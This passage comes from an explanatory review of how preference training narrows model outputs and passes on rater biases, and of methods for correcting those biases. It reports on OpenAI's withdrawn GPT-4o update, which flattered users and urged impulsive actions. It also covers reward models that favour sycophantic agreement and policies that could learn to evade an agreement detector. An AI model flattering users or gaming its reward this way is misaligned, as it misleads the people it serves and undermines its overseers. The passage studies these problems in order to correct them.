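| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before the developers used any preference labels. They had trained Think, which reasons at length before answering, to imitate examples from just two other models. Instruct's SFT started from the Think version and used a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training examples matters, although retraining a model that had already lost variety may also have affected Instruct's results.

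Even Instruct's loss at the DPO stage is hard to attribute to human raters. Karouzos and colleagues describe no human-labelled pairs there, and GPT models judged some of the pairs added for Instruct. Those judgments might reflect preferences the models inherited from humans, but the experiment didn't test for that.

The optimiser can also reduce variety when the labels are unbiased. Suppose a model gives each of ten answers 10% of the time, and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the others'. At β = 0.02, the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148, and gives it 94% of the time. The raters were right that it was better, but its small advantage leaves only 6% for the other nine combined.

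RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, shows that optimisation doesn't always reduce variety. But its reward usually had little to do with the tasks where variety is most desirable. Its stories, for example, were about as varied as the base model's but no better. Where the reward did apply, the reduction could be large. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

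All three versions began with the same base model, so the base model cannot explain why they lost different amounts. It probably influences which answers remain likely after training, because training multiplies the probabilities that the base model already gives.

A model can also lose variety by dropping wrong answers, which is an improvement. For example, a model that answers the survival question "yes" half the time and "you cannot tell" the other half gets better if it stops giving the false answer, "yes". When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on one set of programming problems. With stories, the loss of variety is harder to separate from the improvement in quality. The number of effectively distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while an AI judge preferred the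 trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Typicality bias could still add to these losses when people supply the labels. But the Olmo results show that a model can lose most of its variety without typicality bias, so uniform output is not by itself evidence of this bias in a model's raters.

### Predictable writers, little-changed judges

A preference for typical text might appear in a model's judgements as well as its writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested both at each training stage of two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how unlikely each token was according to the other family's base model.

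Compared with the base model's stories, those written after SFT were 9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24.9% less for Zephyr. After DPO, they were 7.0% and 24.0% less surprising than the base model's. By this measure, SFT made the writing more predictable, and preference training did not increase the effect.

A second measure gave a different result for DPO. The researchers compared how predictable each story was to its family's final model and to its base model. In both families, DPO stories were more predictable to the final model, relative to the base model, than SFT stories were. Some of this difference is unavoidable because models predict their own writing well. But OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories showed the same change, even though neither of the models that scored them had written them. DPO may therefore have moved the writing towards the family's own style without making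 it more predictable to an outside model.

Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. When the question was which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. The study was too small to rule out a larger increase, and the upper bound was about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

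This is only weak evidence against the idea that raters pass on typicality bias. GPT-4 labelled the preference data for Zephyr, so human taste could have influenced Zephyr only indirectly. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so the researchers could not separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for one stage's writing. Finally, a model's answer to a question about two stories may not match the reward that DPO built into its own writing.

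Training did affect the judges in other ways. When asked which text was "more creative", Zephyr's SFT version chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time, but it chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was "better". A developer who replaces human raters with such a model could therefore get very different labels by changing one word in the question.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build fairer pairs by having one model write stories that differed only in predictability. Making the model's word choice more random produced less predictable stories, but some no longer made sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and in six of them preferred the more predictable story.

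Eight pairs, half of them chosen for being extreme, are too few for a firm conclusion. They do show why it would be difficult to run the experiment proposed for HelpSteer, which requires rewording an answer to change its predictability but not its quality. They are also consistent with the possibility that some of what looks like typicality bias in raters is good judgement.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

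Training on people's approval has had an unintended effect on a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

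OpenAI's explanation implicated user feedback rather than paid raters' judgements. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, while the user signal scores it 0.8 above. If the user signal has 30% of the weight, the flattering answer trails by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11. At 50%, it leads by 0.15, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

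OpenAI released the update after its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. The trial had the same weakness as the new training signal, because people who like agreeable answers will also approve of a more agreeable model.

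The account comes from OpenAI itself and describes several changes made together, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI did not report what the same update would have done without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's questions and have instructions about accuracy, whereas a ChatGPT user has asked the question, may already believe what the answer endorses, and can rate the answer for any reason. If Shapira and colleagues are right that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, user feedback should favour flattery more than paid ratings do.

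## Trials of corrections

Trying a correction can also test what caused a bias. If better instructions change what raters choose, the old instructions were part of the reason for the old choices. Corrections made later in the pipeline provide weaker evidence about causes. For example, a developer who penalises bold text will get less of it whether the excess came from the raters, the base model or the optimiser.

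### Teaching raters how to choose

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare paths on a grid rather than pieces of text. A delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People can judge a path by its partial return, which is the points collected along it, or by its regret, which is how far each move falls short of the best one available. The two measures can rank paths differently, because a path that picks up coins while leading away from the destination may collect more points than the first few moves of the best route.

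Every participant learned the point values first, so the researchers knew what a good outcome was worth and could try to change only how people judged the paths. They taught one group to calculate partial return, taught another to calculate regret, and gave a third neither lesson. Each group had ten people, and each person labelled 50 pairs. Both lessons shifted choices significantly towards the measure taught.

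The researchers gave the same lessons to new groups but collected their choices in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values. The lesson on partial return carried over, but the one on regret did not. People who had learned regret reported more trouble focusing and following the method, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it tired them. Untrained people's choices were also already closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

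Rewording the question takes less effort than training raters. Groups of nine people saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording moved choices slightly towards partial return, while the third had no significant effect on how closely choices followed regret. In a follow-up with random tunnels on the map, neither new wording had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved choices towards a measure it wasn't designed for. With so few people in each group, one or two unusual participants could account for much of a small difference.

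These results are evidence that a label depends partly on how developers ask for it. For the survival question, "Which answer do you prefer?" lets a rater favor the easier answer, whereas "Does the conclusion follow from the user's figure?" directs the rater to the error. But nobody in these experiments judged chatbot answers. Teaching raters about survival rates would correct their judgment on this question, but the next cross-domain answer might depend on genetics or tax law. Raters would need a general habit of checking how facts combine, and the harder of the two methods did not transfer even between two simple games.

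The lessons also taught people to follow whichever measure the experimenters had picked, so a developer with a poor idea of what makes a good answer could pass that idea on to raters just as efficiently.

### Giving raters guidelines and tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI selected 26 million preference pairs for a family of reward models. People checked a small share of the data. AI judges and earlier reward models then sorted the rest, guided by the human labels.

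The company tested parts of this procedure in the first of its eight rounds. AI judges working alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. With human checking, the score rose 2.3 points above the starting model's. Showing AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none. The paper describes the condition with human checking once as human checking alone and once as human and AI checking together, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two.

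A second test varied what the human raters had to work with:

| What raters had | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes, with a guideline for that pair | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a checking protocol | 3.2 |

The same raters labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before they started, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could easily have come from differences between the sets. Those differences are less able to explain the extra 2.1 points from the full protocol, although practice may have helped if the raters did that condition last. The result suggests that much of the raters' error had come from things they could not check, since a search engine would do little to change a settled preference for easy answers.

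This is encouraging for cross-domain answers. The protocol required raters to fact-check with a search engine, and a rater who searched for whether higher survival means fewer deaths would probably find the explanation. But a rater would have to suspect a problem before searching for it, and the linear answer gives little reason to suspect one.

The AI-written guideline could introduce its own bias. If its criterion were a clear and encouraging account of how screening works, raters would check for the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by having people edit the notes and make the final judgement. The later, fully automatic stage had no such supervision, and AI judges can lean towards crowdworkers' preferences. The benchmarks don't rule out bias either, because some of them measure agreement with human preferences, and a reward model could score well on those by sharing the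 raters' bias.

The benefit of cleaner data evidently also depends on the starting model. On test pairs where style favours the worse answer, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 86.5% of the time, while the one built on Qwen3 8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, did so only 70.1% of the time.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

Developers can also keep the labels and change how much each one counts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an AI judge estimate $D$, the probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each label then gets its own rationality parameter:

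$$\rho = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which ρ is 0.5, and $k$ sets how sharply ρ falls around $\theta$. The reward model trains in the usual way, except that ρ multiplies the score difference for each label. The researchers used $\theta = 0.4$ and $k = 30$ on their larger dataset, which gives a choice with $D = 0.3$ a ρ of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.5$ a ρ of 0.05.

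ρ can change which answer leads only if it depends on what the rater chose. Suppose the linear answer wins 60 votes in 100, and the judge assigns $D = 0.5$ to votes for it and $D = 0.3$ to votes for the cross-domain answer. The scores that best fit the weighted votes put the cross-domain answer ahead by about 3.3, although it is really better by only 0.3. If the judge mistakenly swapped the two values, the linear answer would lead by about 4.2, so the judge's opinion determines the ranking almost regardless of the votes.

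Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000, that psychologists and AI researchers designed to provoke known biases. One question describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

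The researchers paired each correct answer with one that showed the bias and generated the labels themselves instead of collecting human ratings. They usually gave the biased answer three votes for every one they gave the correct answer. They then trained a reward model and a policy on the labeled pairs. Before this training, the policy chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger set.

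| Votes for the correct and the biased answer | Correct after training, ρ fixed at 1 | Correct after training, ρ adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The collapse to 1.8% is roughly what the formula for the ideal policy predicts. A three-to-one vote for the biased answer raises its reward above the other answer's by ln 3, or 1.10. With the KL coefficient at 0.04, that difference multiplies the biased answer's odds by about $e^{27}$. On the smaller set, adjusting ρ gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with about 10% without the adjustment. The adjusted policy scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained one, but with only 21 test questions, that difference could be due to chance.

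Three results support the proposed mechanism. Assigning ρ at random did no better than fixing it. On the larger set, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was close to chance. Indicating to the reward model only that a question was likely to provoke bias, and not whether the chosen answer showed it, also brought no improvement.

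These results are evidence about the correction but reveal little about human raters, because the researchers constructed the bias and knew the right answers. Every pair had one right and one wrong answer, so recognising the biased answer amounted to recognising the wrong one. The researchers also used known answers to tune $\theta$ and $k$ and, on the larger set, to reverse the judge's scores for biases it consistently got backwards. They compared the method with fixed and random values of ρ, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone. If a judge can detect that the linear answer's conclusion doesn't follow, a developer hardly needs the raters' votes on that question. If the judge rates the linear answer as more convincing, the correction would discount votes that should have counted.

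Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI overrules what people said they preferred. They respond that they overrule people only where long-running experiments show that people reason badly. This defence works for the question about Linda, where anyone can verify the logic. But a layperson who picks the linear answer may be sensibly relying on the part they can check, and a catalogue of cognitive biases can't be used to determine when to overrule them.

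### Retraining on altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had found that reward models overvalue jargon and vagueness, tried to train these preferences away. They took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the reward model on pairs of the original preferred answer and the rewritten rejected one, mixing in ordinary comparisons so that the new pairs would not distort the model in other ways.

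The reward models' average conflict with the human majority across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not overvalued structure or sycophancy before this training, so teaching them to penalize both moved them further from human judgement.

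The experiment treated all five features as faults from the start, but the human judges didn't consider lists a fault. The experiment also can't show where the original preferences came from, since training on pairs in which the response with jargon always loses would lead almost any reward model to score jargon lower.

The drop in bias toward vague answers could help cross-domain answers, because the reward model would be less likely to favor answers that mention several fields and use none of them. Applying the method directly to cross-domain answers is harder. GPT-4o can add a list to an answer without changing its argument, but it can't do the same with a second field on which the conclusion depends. A developer could instead commission two kinds of pair. In one, the second field changes the conclusion, and the answer that uses it is labeled as better. In the other, the second field has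 no bearing on the conclusion, and the simpler answer is labeled as better. Building such pairs would require people who know both fields, and the reward model might still learn some cue in the wording.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Retraining isn't the only way to change a reward model. Before it outputs a score, it represents an answer as a long list of numbers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, averaged these numbers over answers that had a feature and over answers that didn't. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length one, gives a direction $p$, called a linear probe. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of each new answer:

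$$h' = h - s\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength $s$ is 1 for complete removal. If $h$ had just two numbers, (3, 4), and the feature's direction were (1, 0), complete removal would leave (0, 4), and the score could no longer depend on the first number.

The researchers tested five reward models, three of which came from Liu and colleagues' carefully selected data. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long correct ones. An older model favoured the long answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove a preference for length, and apparently as a result, these models gave long answers such low scores that they sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Removing the length direction reduced both biases. It also worked on other material, where the older model's correlation between length and score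 fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

To test how the models handled uncertainty, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, and hedging a correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the correction, the models tended to score the plain version higher when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version higher when they hadn't. The correction also made three of the models less sensitive to the order of the answer options.

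Removing a direction can remove useful information along with the bias. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues appended a stated confidence level to each answer and measured the correlation between the level a reward model scored highest and whether the model had scored the correct answer highest. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, where only a weaker correction avoided the damage. With all the corrections combined, accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, the statistical test for harm allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that benchmark's leaderboard.

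The method failed for sycophancy. On questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, the models favoured a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the user suggested it. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced their agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. This makes sense if agreement with the user is partly a useful sign that an answer is correct. Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style, where a reward model scores an answer higher or lower the more it resembles a particular language model's writing, as resistant to correction, but the failed correction they describe was for sycophancy.

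The cross-domain answer to the survival question opens with "You cannot tell from that figure". If a reward model mistakes this for hedging, the uncertainty correction might help the answer. But the sentence is a firm claim about what the figure can show, so its representation may not lie in the direction for "I'm not entirely sure".

A probe for whether an answer combines fields would probably have the same problem as the probe for agreement. A second field improves some answers and clutters others, so the probe's direction would contain information about quality as well as bias. Even if the direction could be removed cleanly, this would only stop the reward from depending on whether an answer combines fields. The better answer would then score higher only if the reward model could identify it in some other way.

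### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its score during policy training. Their aim is a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that exactly one policy fits this description. On a prompt with a false belief, training reaches it by subtracting a penalty $\tau$ from the score of every answer that agrees:

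$$\tau = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the starting model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is its average over correcting answers. If training would reduce agreement even without the penalty, the penalty is zero. The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers, so it doesn't change their order relative to one another.

Suppose we treat the linear answer to the survival question as agreement with the user's hope that the programme has worked. With a lead of 0.4 and β at 0.2, $m_1$ is 7.39 and $m_0$ is 1, so the minimal penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This cancels the lead exactly, and the linear answer keeps its original share of 70%. The penalty therefore stops training from making the problem worse, but doesn't reduce the agreement that was already there. Unbiased labels would have reduced the linear answer's share to 34%. Matching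 that would take a penalty of 0.7, the full size of the bias, which can't be worked out from the labels alone.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy in best-of-N selection. This result does not necessarily conflict with the failed probe correction, because the two corrections do different things. Fein and colleagues wanted to keep helpful agreement, whereas a penalty restricted to false beliefs does not affect it. Applying that restriction requires knowing which beliefs are false. The theory also calls for a different penalty on each prompt. Shapira and colleagues consider that impractical and suggest a single value for all false-belief prompts, which limits agreement only on average.

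Developers also need a detector for agreement, such as an AI judge. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often imply a view through selective framing, so a detector may fail to distinguish neutrality from mild endorsement. A policy trained against it could then learn to agree in ways the detector misses. To protect cross-domain answers, the detector would have to identify when an answer wrongly stays within one field. A detector that could do this for the survival question could directly mark the linear answer wrong.

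### Asking for several answers

The last correction, verbalized sampling, needs no training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who also proposed the account of typicality bias, proposed asking the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this raised diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for a single answer.

The less typical answers had evidently survived training, since changing the prompt was enough to bring them back. This fits the formula for typicality bias, in which unusual answers become rarer but their probability never reaches zero. The result doesn't show that raters made these answers rare, because supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety, as it did in the Olmo 3 models.

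For the survival question, a list could help a user who would otherwise see only the linear answer. If a trained policy gives that answer 95% of the time, asking the question five separate times has only a 23% chance of producing at least one cross-domain answer. A request for five different answers might do better because it discourages repetition, although the creative writing results can't confirm that for factual questions. The stated probabilities could also mislead, because a policy that has learned to favour the linear answer may well report it as the most likely one.

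This method does not require a developer or AI judge to define bias. It leaves the user to choose between answers, which may include both "yes" and "you cannot tell", and the user has no more training in epidemiology than the rater did.
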